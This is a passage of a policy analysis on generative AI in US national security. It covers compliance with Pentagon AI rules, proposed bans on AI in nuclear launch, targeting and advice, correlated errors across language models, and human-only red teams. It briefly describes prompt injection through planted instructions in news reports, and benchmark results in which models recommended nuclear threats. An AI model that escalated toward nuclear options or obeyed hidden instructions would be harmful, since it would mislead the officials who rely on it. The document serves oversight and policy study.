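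A company's limits on the use of its model are also an uncertain safeguard. Voters did not choose Anthropic, and Lin's findings suggest that the company could not have detected a breach of its terms. Another supplier may offer a model with no such terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns.

### Evidence of compliance

According to CDAO (2026), more than 1.6 million people in a workforce of about three million had used GenAI.mil by June 2026. They had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. These figures do not measure how many users checked the answers.

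Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, an official guide for military programmers, says software teams across the department are deploying AI assistants and agents faster than governance can keep up. It warns that when nobody defines what an agent may do, the tool's default settings determine its permissions. The guide does not give a rate of violations, and it covers software teams rather than officers writing assessments, but the Pentagon has since written its most detailed rules for software work.

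Some rules are much easier to audit than others. An inspector general could compare the Navy's inventory with the tools running on its networks, or search GenAI.mil for classified material. The duty to verify is harder to audit because an officer who checked the model's output and one who didn't can submit identical memos. GenAI.mil can keep a user's past chats, so an auditor could take a sample of finished papers, find the chats behind them and look for errors copied from the chats into the papers. Even then, an accurate memo would not prove that anyone had checked it, since the model might have been right.

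## Keeping AI out of nuclear decisions

Pentagon staff may use a language model for most written work if they check its output. Several governments have set a stricter standard for nuclear weapons by promising that a human will always control the decision to use them. These promises mostly concern the launch itself. No published US rule now forbids a model from advising the president on whether to order a nuclear strike, and none of the main bills in Congress clearly would.

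### Four possible bans

A ban could stop AI from authorising or executing a launch, choosing targets, assessing whether an attack is under way, or advising the leader. These jobs happen at different times. Planners match weapons to targets mostly in peacetime. Warning officers have minutes to assess an attack. Advice can reach a leader at any point, and it includes a summary of the adversary's intentions or a prediction of how Beijing would respond to a threat.

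US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which the retired general Jack Shanahan (2025) describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Force management covers the upkeep and deployment of the weapons, planning produces the war plans, and situation monitoring gathers information about threats and possible targets. Decision-making includes the review and consultation before an order, and force direction carries the order out. Advice to a leader does not fall under just one function. Consultation is part of decision-making, but much of what a leader hears begins as situation monitoring, which extends to "worldwide events of interest". An official who promises to keep AI out of nuclear decision-making could therefore mean a single order by the president or the months of intelligence work behind it.

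### How the 2024 Framework allowed AI advice

The 2024 Framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Because it included "informing," the rule covered missile warning and intelligence as well as the launch itself. For example, an agency could not have connected a missile-detection program directly to the president's screen without a person checking its warnings first.

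The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* required a human in the loop for nuclear decisions but did not limit what a model could contribute to them. An officer who read the president a model's estimate that China was preparing a nuclear strike would have satisfied the rule, even if the officer did not understand the estimate, had not compared it with other evidence and had no time to question it. An aide who approved a model's options memo after thirty seconds would also have satisfied it.

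The Framework did not define "critical" either, so an agency could decide that a background summary was not critical, even if it shaped how the president read everything else. Because the prohibition applied only to deliberately removing the human, it did not cover staff who gradually stopped checking a model they had come to trust.

The formula is older than the Framework. In its 2022 nuclear policy, quoted in a techyes article about a bill in Congress, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for the same kinds of action. Officials wrote the policy before the release of ChatGPT and were probably thinking more of automated launch systems than of software that drafts memos. The 2022 sentence is slightly stronger than the Framework's because it creates a duty to keep the human there, which the Pentagon would breach even if the human dropped out by accident.

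### What the rescission left

The Framework's prohibition ended when the Framework was rescinded. The published text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent, although the classified annex may contain one. The remaining American statements on human control come from Congress, the Pentagon and President Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping.

Only the statement by Congress has the status of law. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it lists are the working of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". A person must therefore act for a launch to happen, so a system that fired unless someone stopped it would violate the policy. But the principle applies to carrying out a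 decision, and the section does not mention using AI to inform one. It also has no penalty, reporting duty or other means of enforcement. Its main advantage over the Framework is that a president alone cannot rescind it.

The same section encourages AI in other nuclear work. In Congress's view, AI could make warning networks more secure, planning more efficient and simulations of nuclear weapons better. The advocacy group Encode helped develop the section, and Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes it as allowing AI in early warning. The text is narrower because, on early warning, it mentions only the security of the networks. It does not mention using AI to judge whether an attack is under way, but it does not forbid this either.

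The Pentagon's 2022 sentence predates NSM-25, so the rescission probably did not affect it, but it is unclear whether the Trump administration still treats the sentence as policy. There is some evidence that it does. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear forces, told senators that AI would stay "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

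Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima in November 2024. Shanahan describes it as an agreement that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or executing a nuclear launch. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, reports that the two leaders renewed their commitment to keeping a human in the loop. Under either description, a leader could honour the statement while relying entirely on a model's advice. The statement binds neither government, and Shanahan doubted in 2025 that anyone could yet know whether later administrations would follow it. It is valuable because it put China's position on record. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study AI and nuclear stability, called it "a valuable first step" in a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks.

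### Britain, France, Russia and the United Nations

Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise in 2022. In a UN working paper, the three governments said they would maintain "human control and involvement" in the actions critical to informing and executing their nuclear decisions. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. The promise therefore applies to any technology, but the three governments did not say whether an officer who forwards a machine's assessment counts as human involvement. The US State Department later put nearly the same sentence into a draft of its 2023 declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

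Russia was not a party to the three-power paper or the Biden-Xi statement. It has the most relevant history, because the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic retaliation system. Russia's clearest recent position is a United Nations vote that is hard to interpret.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. According to the United Nations, the resolution demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that all the nuclear-weapon states either opposed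 the resolution or abstained. China did not vote against it, so it must have abstained.

The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control, so a vote against the resolution does not mean that a government wants machines to launch its missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote to the Trump administration's wider opposition to international rules on AI. The US delegation had complained that another resolution, on military AI in general, risked "creating a global governance regime". Russia may also support human control but object to the General Assembly demanding it, though its vote alone does not show whether this is so.

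General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and none of the nuclear-weapon states supported this one. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* identifies the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the resolution's main limitations.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, scheduled for April and May 2026 in New York, gave governments another opportunity to agree to keep AI out of nuclear decisions. It is unclear whether they agreed on anything about AI. These conferences decide by consensus, so a single nuclear power can block a text. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so an agreement there would not have included them.

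### The proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act, which Congress has not yet passed, would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. This would be stronger than section 1638, which specifies only what AI should not compromise. However, the ban may not be absolute. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) summarises the text as a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons or apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". If that condition also applies to nuclear launches, the draft would require human judgment without excluding AI.

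The committee's draft also sets general rules for military AI, but these may not cover AI that advises on nuclear decisions. The stricter of two categories in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes AI whose failure would severely affect its mission, which fits missile-warning AI. But the same section exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons, and this exemption could apply to both a warning program and a planning assistant.

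There are reasons to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons by law, even though nobody in the US government openly proposes to allow it. The sponsors of a similar bill in 2023 cited a national AI commission's 2021 recommendation that the United States affirm such a ban. A statute would also last longer than a policy, as the fate of the Framework shows.

Unlike the 2023 bill, the committee's draft does not cover targeting. Kirsten Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

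Targeting matters because a mistake can remain in a plan for years. Suppose a model helps choose targets for a limited strike and lists a Chinese leadership bunker as an ordinary air-defence site. A president who later orders the strike would believe it spares China's leaders, but Beijing would see an attempt to kill them. A ban on AI launch decisions would not have prevented the mistake, because a human would have authorised the launch.

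Gillibrand's bill would make it Pentagon policy that AI may support analysis and recommendations but may not replace accountable human judgment. Its definition of a high-consequence application includes uses relating to nuclear command and "military decision support in time-sensitive operations", so an AI system that gives advice in a crisis could qualify. But neither use is among the categories the defense secretary must designate, so the bill's extra rules might apply to these uses only if the secretary added them. If the secretary did, an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve the system after realistic testing. The Pentagon would also have to notify Congress 15 days before the system's first use, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

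The bill is also inconsistent. It lists nuclear target selection and launch among the uses that need senior approval, but bans both outright three sections later.

The bills by Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff, as MeriTalk describes them, stay close to the launch decision.

In the table below, "human" means a person must stay involved but AI may contribute, and "no AI" means AI may not do the job. A dash means the instrument sets no limit.

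| Instrument | Status | Launch | Targets | Attack assessment | Advice to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon nuclear policy, 2022 | Unclear whether still policy | Human | Human, if critical | Human, if critical | Human, if critical |
| British, French and US paper, 2022 | Political promise | Human | Human, if critical | Human, if critical | Human, if critical |
| 2024 Framework | Rescinded | Human | Human, if critical | Human, if critical | Human, if critical |
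| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Political promise | Human | – | – | – |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 act | Law, with no enforcement | Human | – | – | – |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Not binding | Human | Human, within nuclear command systems | Human, within nuclear command systems | Human, within nuclear command systems |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 | Pending | No AI, perhaps with a condition | – | – | – |
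| Gillibrand's bill | Pending | No AI | No AI | Senior approval, if designated | Senior approval, if designated |
| Slotkin's bill | Pending | No AI | – | – | – |
| Schiff's bill | Pending | Human | – | – | – |

### AI upstream of nuclear decisions

Most of these instruments rely on officials to recognize when a nuclear decision begins. But models used only for conventional intelligence can influence a nuclear decision before any formal nuclear process starts.

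Suppose that during a blockade of Taiwan, a program that sorts satellite pictures reports Chinese missile units leaving their bases. The missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. A language model summarises the report for the Pentagon and writes that China is dispersing its nuclear forces, and two other agencies repeat the sentence. The president puts bombers on alert, and China notices and raises its own alert level. Officials open the nuclear plans only after this has happened. People make every decision from then on without AI, but those decisions still start from the language model's mistake.

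Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considers this kind of influence harder to understand and control than automated launch. He warns that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they see. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and far more ordinary sensors, networks and weapons feed into them or could. An error can pass from one system to the next, and in a crisis there may be no time to trace it.

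An adversary could also exploit these connections. Shanahan's examples are faked recordings of political or military leaders and false reports tailored by a language model to distort the indicators that warning staff watch. A ban on AI within nuclear command would not stop false material from entering through ordinary intelligence. Shanahan is also concerned about AI agents, because specifying everything an agent must not do is harder than giving it a task.

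AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even when it makes no mistakes. If AI made one country's conventional surveillance good enough to track another's missile submarines or mobile launchers, the second country could no longer be confident its weapons would survive a first strike. In a crisis, it might feel pressure to use them early. A promise to keep humans in control of the launch would not reduce that pressure.

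The evidence for the upstream objection is mostly indirect. Shanahan describes how a conventional AI system could mislead nuclear decision-makers but gives no case in which one did. The way the Pentagon is adopting AI supports him, though. Scharre and Depp say that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" there while it concentrates on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it has used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran. AI is therefore spreading fastest in work that the nuclear bans don't cover. It may also be moving closer to the nuclear systems themselves. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems, whereas Scharre and Depp mention continuing work on AI for the systems' cybersecurity.

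### The case for decision support

Cotton promised in his testimony that humans would keep authority, but he also said that Strategic Command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". Supporters of this approach argue that a president who may have only minutes to decide needs accurate information quickly. If software can combine sensor data in seconds, people have more time to think.

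Shanahan accepts part of the argument and lists several ways in which AI might make a nuclear crisis less likely, such as earlier and more consistent warning, better tools for checking arms control agreements, and safer and more reliable warheads. A ban on all AI in nuclear work would give these up. AI can also give useful advice. In the George Mason wargame, GPT-4 raised options that the human committee had missed, and a president considering a nuclear threat should probably hear such alternatives.

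The argument from speed is strongest for missile warning, where a missile's flight time sets the deadline, and weaker for most of what a language model would write. Shanahan notes that in some nuclear crises leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate, so saving an hour on an options memo would matter little. He also thinks the danger of greatly shortening nuclear decisions probably outweighs the benefits. Cotton's word "accelerate" could mean either that the president receives the facts sooner or that the president decides sooner.

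Staff can also check warning data against a second sensor, but no sensor can verify a model's prediction that Beijing will back down after a nuclear threat. Shanahan judged the models of 2025 "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, though models have improved since then.

By these arguments, AI could help to process warning data that independent sensors can confirm, but using it to predict an adversary's nuclear intentions would need much stricter limits.

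### Defining a ban on advice

A workable ban would have to specify which advice it covers. The simplest approach is to list the nuclear command systems and keep language models off them. Officials could check compliance by inspecting the software, but an officer could still read a model's summary on another network and repeat it during a nuclear conference.

A ban could instead begin at a particular moment, such as when a nuclear conference opens or when staff first prepare nuclear options. Staff would know clearly when to stop using models. In the Taiwan example, this ban would come too late, because the mistaken sentence is already in three agencies' papers by then.

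A broader definition, based on content, could prohibit language models from writing or altering any paper that recommends nuclear use, a nuclear threat or a change in nuclear alert, or that judges whether an adversary is preparing nuclear forces. Nuclear threats belong on that list because the models in Jensen's benchmark recommended threats far more often than use. But an analyst may not know at the time that a paragraph about missile crews will end up in a nuclear briefing.

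Drafters would also have to decide what counts as writing. Agencies could hardly process their intelligence at all if the ban covered translation, search and the ranking of intercepts, but if these were exempt, a model's rankings could still determine which reports an analyst opened. The definition of AI matters too, because computers have helped interpret warning data for decades and a broad definition might prohibit software that works well.

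No definition would keep every trace of AI out of a nuclear decision, so Shanahan proposes disclosure for uses that a ban cannot cover. Leaders would require staff to say whenever they had used generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. He adds that models used for other purposes can influence those assessments without anyone mentioning it, so staff would have to repeat the disclosure whenever a claim moved from one document to the next. It would be reasonable to ban model-written text in the final nuclear papers and require disclosure for everything that feeds into them.

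### Monitoring and verification

A government can monitor its own staff more easily than it can convince another government. Gillibrand's bill would require each system it designates to have logs good enough for an investigation, a named human decision-maker with a practical ability to override the system, and fallback procedures in case it fails. The decision-maker would also need access to the reasons for important outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible", so that access may be limited for a language model.

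Fallback procedures could be used to test human control. Strategic Command could turn the AI off without warning during an exercise and see whether officers still reach a sound assessment in time. If they could not, the human in the loop would depend on the model, regardless of policy. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear system in a real crisis.

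Verification between governments is much harder. Governments can use inspectors and satellites to count each other's missile silos and submarines, but not to see whether a person or a program interpreted a warning. A government could show visitors two officers turning launch keys and install new software the next day. It would not let foreign inspectors examine the software, since the details could help an enemy disable it. Even with full access, inspectors could confirm only that an officer was present, not how much the officer relied on the model.

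The ban on AI launch decisions can survive weak verification because few leaders want to give up control of their nuclear weapons. A leader who expects to die in a first strike may be an exception, as the history of Perimeter suggests. Leaders have less self-interest in keeping a ban on AI advice. Each government might believe that its rival was secretly using better analysis, and neither could prove otherwise. Shanahan warns that the mere suspicion that a state has reduced human oversight could be destabilising.

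More modest steps could reduce that suspicion. Shanahan recommends clear public statements by the leaders of nuclear states and talks among officials and outside experts. Governments could use the talks to compare definitions or explain which steps in their procedures require a person. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. None of this would be proof, but a government that had described its procedures in detail would find it harder to change them quietly, because more of its own officials would know what it had promised.

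A government can benefit from disclosing the use of language models to its own leaders without verifying that other countries do the same. A US president who learns that a model wrote the key sentence in an intelligence assessment can ask to see the original reports, whatever rules China follows.

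## Requiring advice from different models

A president who doubts one model's interpretation of Beijing's intentions could also have other models analyze the same reports. Under the proposal for model diversity, staff would routinely put each important question to several models and investigate whenever the answers differed. British officials suggested such comparisons in the 2024 Alan Turing Institute study. In *AI in Government*, a post on the forum LessWrong, prue (2025) calls the idea "ensemble governance" and wants the strictest version for national security.

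Requiring advice from different models helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that models from rival companies often make the same mistakes, so a majority vote adds little. Disagreement between models can still be a useful warning.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether Chinese ships will turn back, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. Exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases, since any of the three could be the one that is right. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time, less than a third as often as a single model.

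Now suppose the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.6, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the two always fail together. The beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe correlated errors, assumes that some questions are harder than others for all the models. One model's mistake therefore suggests that the question is hard and that the next model is more likely to fail too. If the first *j* models have all failed, the next one fails with probability (0.04 + 0.6*j*) / (0.4 + 0.6*j*). That gives 10% for the first model, 64% for the second if the first was wrong, and 77.5% for the third if both others were wrong.

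All three models are wrong in 0.1 × 0.64 × 0.775 = 4.96% of cases, and exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1 × 0.64 × 0.225 = 4.32%. So the majority is wrong in about 9.3% of cases, almost as often as one model alone (10%).

| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 84.2% |
| One wrong | 24.3% | 6.5% |
| Two wrong | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
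| **Majority wrong** | **2.8%** | **9.3%** |

The majority's error rate depends on how often all three models fail together, as well as on the correlation between pairs. With a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the rate could be anywhere from 6.4% to 13.6%, so a majority vote could do worse than a single model.

The table gives more support to treating disagreement as a warning. In the correlated case, the models disagree on about 11% of questions, and checking those would expose half of any one model's mistakes. The rest would go unnoticed because all three models would give the same wrong answer. With independent errors, checking disagreements would expose 99% of one model's mistakes, but staff would have to check 27% of the questions. When correlated models split two to one, the majority is wrong 40% of the time, so staff have good reason not to discard the minority answer.

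### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers had a similar idea, called N-version programming, long before language models. Separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Engineers assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Once each version had passed 200 required tests, the researchers ran all 27 on one million random cases and compared their results with those of a carefully checked 28th version.

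Six of the programs never failed, and every program succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed. Programs by students at different universities often failed on the same cases, so using separate teams did not make the failures independent.

Some of the causes were ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same error.

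The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little work experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed what they did. They had claimed only that engineers could not calculate the method's reliability as if failures were independent, not that the method never works. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence where failures must be extremely rare. Similarly, there are too few nuclear crises to measure which models fail together.

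Some engineers used different programs only to detect errors. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. Both systems had a safe state to fall back on, but a government in a crisis often does not, because ships, for example, keep moving while staff investigate the disagreement.

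### Measured errors in language models

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a harder set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models chose the same wrong answer even more often, 87% of the time.

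Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models fail on the same question. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and the highest was 0.60. By a standard formula, *k* models with an average correlation *r* are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. An agency could not reach three by adding more models at the same average correlation.

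The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a hypothetical panel whose members made errors independently. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the "errors" were reasonable minority readings.

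*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models sorting software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations, with a correlation of about 0.52. The 0.6 used in the calculation above is at the high end of these two studies but plausible. Even at Kohli's average of 0.39, the majority of three models would be wrong about 8% of the time.

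Forecasting is closer to what a leader wants from a model adviser. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this is bad luck, since three sensible forecasters who each give an event a 20% chance will all have the same large error if it happens. But the models also all overestimated the chance of a "yes" outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If a leader asked three such models whether China will fire on a convoy, they might all overestimate the chance. These models are old, though, and newer ones may not share the bias.

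Using more accurate models may not make their advice more independent. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when different companies had built them. But more accurate models also make fewer errors, so the number of matching errors could fall even as their proportion rises.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that errors in mixed groups of models were weakly correlated enough for voting to help in practice, mainly on tasks with a fixed set of answers. It also notes that groups of models better resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a model inside a text. An adversary who hides instructions in a Taiwanese news report might mislead one model but not another.

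The results also depend on what a panel is compared with. Kohli points out that earlier research found that panels beat their average member, while his panel mostly failed to beat its best member. An agency that knows which model is best for a task would gain little from a vote, but it may not know this in a crisis unlike any it has tested the models on.

Research on military questions suggests that models can reach different answers through similar reasoning. *The Prompt War* (2025) asked several models about military intervention and found that their average answers differed a lot, but most of them gave the greatest weight to public support and the probability of victory. In the CSIS and Scale AI benchmark, Jensen and colleagues found clear differences between models on escalation, yet seven of the eight recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons most often when advising North Korea.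 Three of those seven were American models from rival developers, and four were Chinese.

### Where the shared mistakes come from

Much of the overlap comes from training data, because developers all draw on the public internet. If most published accounts of an earlier Taiwan crisis repeat a mistaken claim about why Beijing backed down, every model is likely to learn it. Spiro suggests that similar tuning adds to the problem, since developers use people's ratings in much the same way to train models to be helpful. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that training models to follow instructions made their mistakes more similar. Developers also evaluate their models on many of the same tests.

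Developers can also train a new model on an existing model's answers, a process called distillation, and the new model can pick up the old one's mistakes along with its skills. Buyers may not know about such a connection. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

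An agency can make the models' errors more correlated by giving them the same material and the same leading question. Suppose staff give three models the same forty reports on the blockade and ask each why Beijing is bluffing. If one report is a Chinese deception, all three models may repeat it, and the wording of the question may lead all three to assume that Beijing is bluffing. This could happen even if the models had nothing in common.

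### Choosing models that fail differently

Buying models from different companies is the easiest approach, but its effect is modest. Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies.

| What the agency varies | What it could change | What may stay the same |
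|---|---|---|
| Company | Tuning and some training data | Public data, methods, a hidden common origin |
| Models, chosen by how rarely they fail together | The pattern of mistakes on past questions | Mistakes on unfamiliar questions |
| Documents | The evidence each model sees | Habits learned in training |
| Wording of the question | The assumption built into it | Evidence and training |

An agency could instead test models on old intelligence questions whose answers it now knows, then choose models that rarely fail together. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes picking each additional model for the information it adds to those already chosen. A slightly weaker model can therefore be more useful than a strong one that repeats the others' mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to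 estimate in advance which models will fail together. It also defines a useful measure of how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong.

Such tests need to cover the subject on which the agency wants advice. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, DeepSeek and GLM gave the most similar answers on escalation but very different answers on arms control. In all 28 pairs of models, the two models gave nearly indistinguishable answers on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons. An agency that chose two models because they differ in one area could find that they agree in another.

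It is easier to vary the documents and the question. One analyst could give a model the intercepted messages while another gives a second model the shipping data, and each could ask what would show that Beijing is bluffing and what would show that it is not. If the models still agreed, their agreement would at least not come from reading the same report. None of these studies tested this arrangement on crisis questions, and a model given only half the evidence may make new mistakes.

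### Combining the answers without hiding dissent

A majority vote among models works well for simple sorting, such as deciding which intercepts mention ammunition, but poorly for advice, because it discards the minority's answer, which may be right. On the questions about Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but the majority was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

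More elaborate ways of counting the votes help little. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate models and, separately, using a statistical method that estimates each model's error rate. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers.

Averaging probabilities can hide a disagreement between models. If three models put the chance of a Chinese attack at 20%, 25% and 70%, the average is about 38%, which none of them gave. A leader would learn more from the three estimates and the reason one is so high.

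Agencies may also want another model to merge the answers into one paragraph, which would save time but let a single model decide what the final paragraph says. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers correct when it shared their mistakes. A merging model could likewise drop a correct dissenting answer that conflicts with its own errors.

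It would be safer to show the answers side by side, with each important claim linked to the report behind it. Staff could then find where the models disagree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) similarly argues for examining the reasoning instead of counting answers. The leader's memo might read: "Two models expect the ships to turn back. The third does not, because of a report that their crews are loading ammunition."

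Staff would need a rule for what counts as disagreement. Three models asked for a page of analysis will always produce different pages, and staff would learn to ignore a warning that appeared every time. The comparison works better if staff ask about specific claims, such as whether Beijing will fire first, and ask each model several times. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, DeepSeek gave the same answer in all five runs on only 25% of prompts, so a split between DeepSeek and another model might disappear on a second try.

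Writing that "three models agree" can overstate the evidence, because by Kohli's measure even nine models were equivalent to only about two independent ones. A memo should not express more confidence because models agree unless the agency has measured how often they are wrong together. If the models disagree and there is no time to investigate, the memo can say that the question is open.

### What "multiple vendors" means in NSPM-11

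NSPM-11, the US rule now in force, requires the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to update their buying procedures so that they can quickly bring in "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". In it, the White House criticises earlier "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and calls for a supply chain that nobody can cut during a conflict. Nguyen also reads the order as protection against any one company becoming a choke point. The memorandum does not require agencies to get a second model's opinion on any question.

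Contracts with several AI companies protect an agency if one company stops supplying its model, but not from mistakes that the models share. According to prue, the Pentagon required from the 1960s to the 1980s that at least two plants be able to make its critical electronic parts. That kept parts coming if one plant closed, but a design flaw would have appeared in the parts from both. The preference for the "most advanced" models could even reduce diversity, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

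NSPM-11 could also leave agencies with fewer models to choose from, because it requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The requirement covers subcontracts, so an agency could not simply get the same model through another firm. Waivers may cover testing or "mission-critical applications", which might let an agency keep a model for comparison. The remaining companies would all be willing to accept the same government terms, but their models would not necessarily make the same mistakes.

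A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon could leave an agency without a model that disagrees with the others. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, Claude was the only model that did not recommend nuclear options most often for North Korea. Its answers may have been no better than the others', but a panel without Claude would have lacked that disagreement.

No published US rule requires staff to consult several models in parallel, and no other government is publicly known to require it. NSPM-11's classified annex or the governance policy due in September 2026 could contain such a rule. The memorandum also orders standard test methods and plans for a test range for national security AI, and either could be a starting point for measuring how often approved models fail together. An officer on GenAI.mil can already put an unclassified question to Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok within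 a few minutes, but no published instruction requires officers to do this or to tell the reader when the models disagree.

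## Analysis and red teams without AI

If models from rival companies tend to make the same mistakes, a leader may learn more from people who have not used a model than from a second model. In a human-only channel, a small group would read the original reports on a crisis, form a judgment before seeing any model's answer, and send that judgment to the leader. No government is publicly known to require such a channel. There seems to be no published test of one in a national security crisis, so the evidence comes from older red teams and from experiments in medicine, forecasting and persuasion.

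A human team working without AI can be useful even if it is less accurate than a model. Suppose a model-assisted assessment answers a yes-or-no question and is wrong 10% of the time. A second model with the same error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's, would repeat 64% of the assessment's mistakes, so comparing the two would expose only 36%. A human team that was wrong 20% of the time, but independently, would expose 80%. The team would also raise many false alarms, because it would disagree with the assessment on 26% of questions and be wrong in about two-thirds of those cases.

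Real teams would be less independent than that. People and models learn from many of the same books and newspapers, and a Chinese deception could fool both.

### How the channel would work

During a blockade of Taiwan, the red team might be four or five people who know China's leadership and navy, including at least one who reads Chinese. It should exclude anyone who wrote the main assessment, since they would be defending their own work.

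The team working without AI would read the intercepts, satellite pictures and embassy cables themselves. They could use maps, spreadsheets and simple keyword searches, but not chatbots, automatic summaries or lists ranked by a model. Translation is harder to settle, because a human linguist could translate the ten most important messages but not ten thousand.

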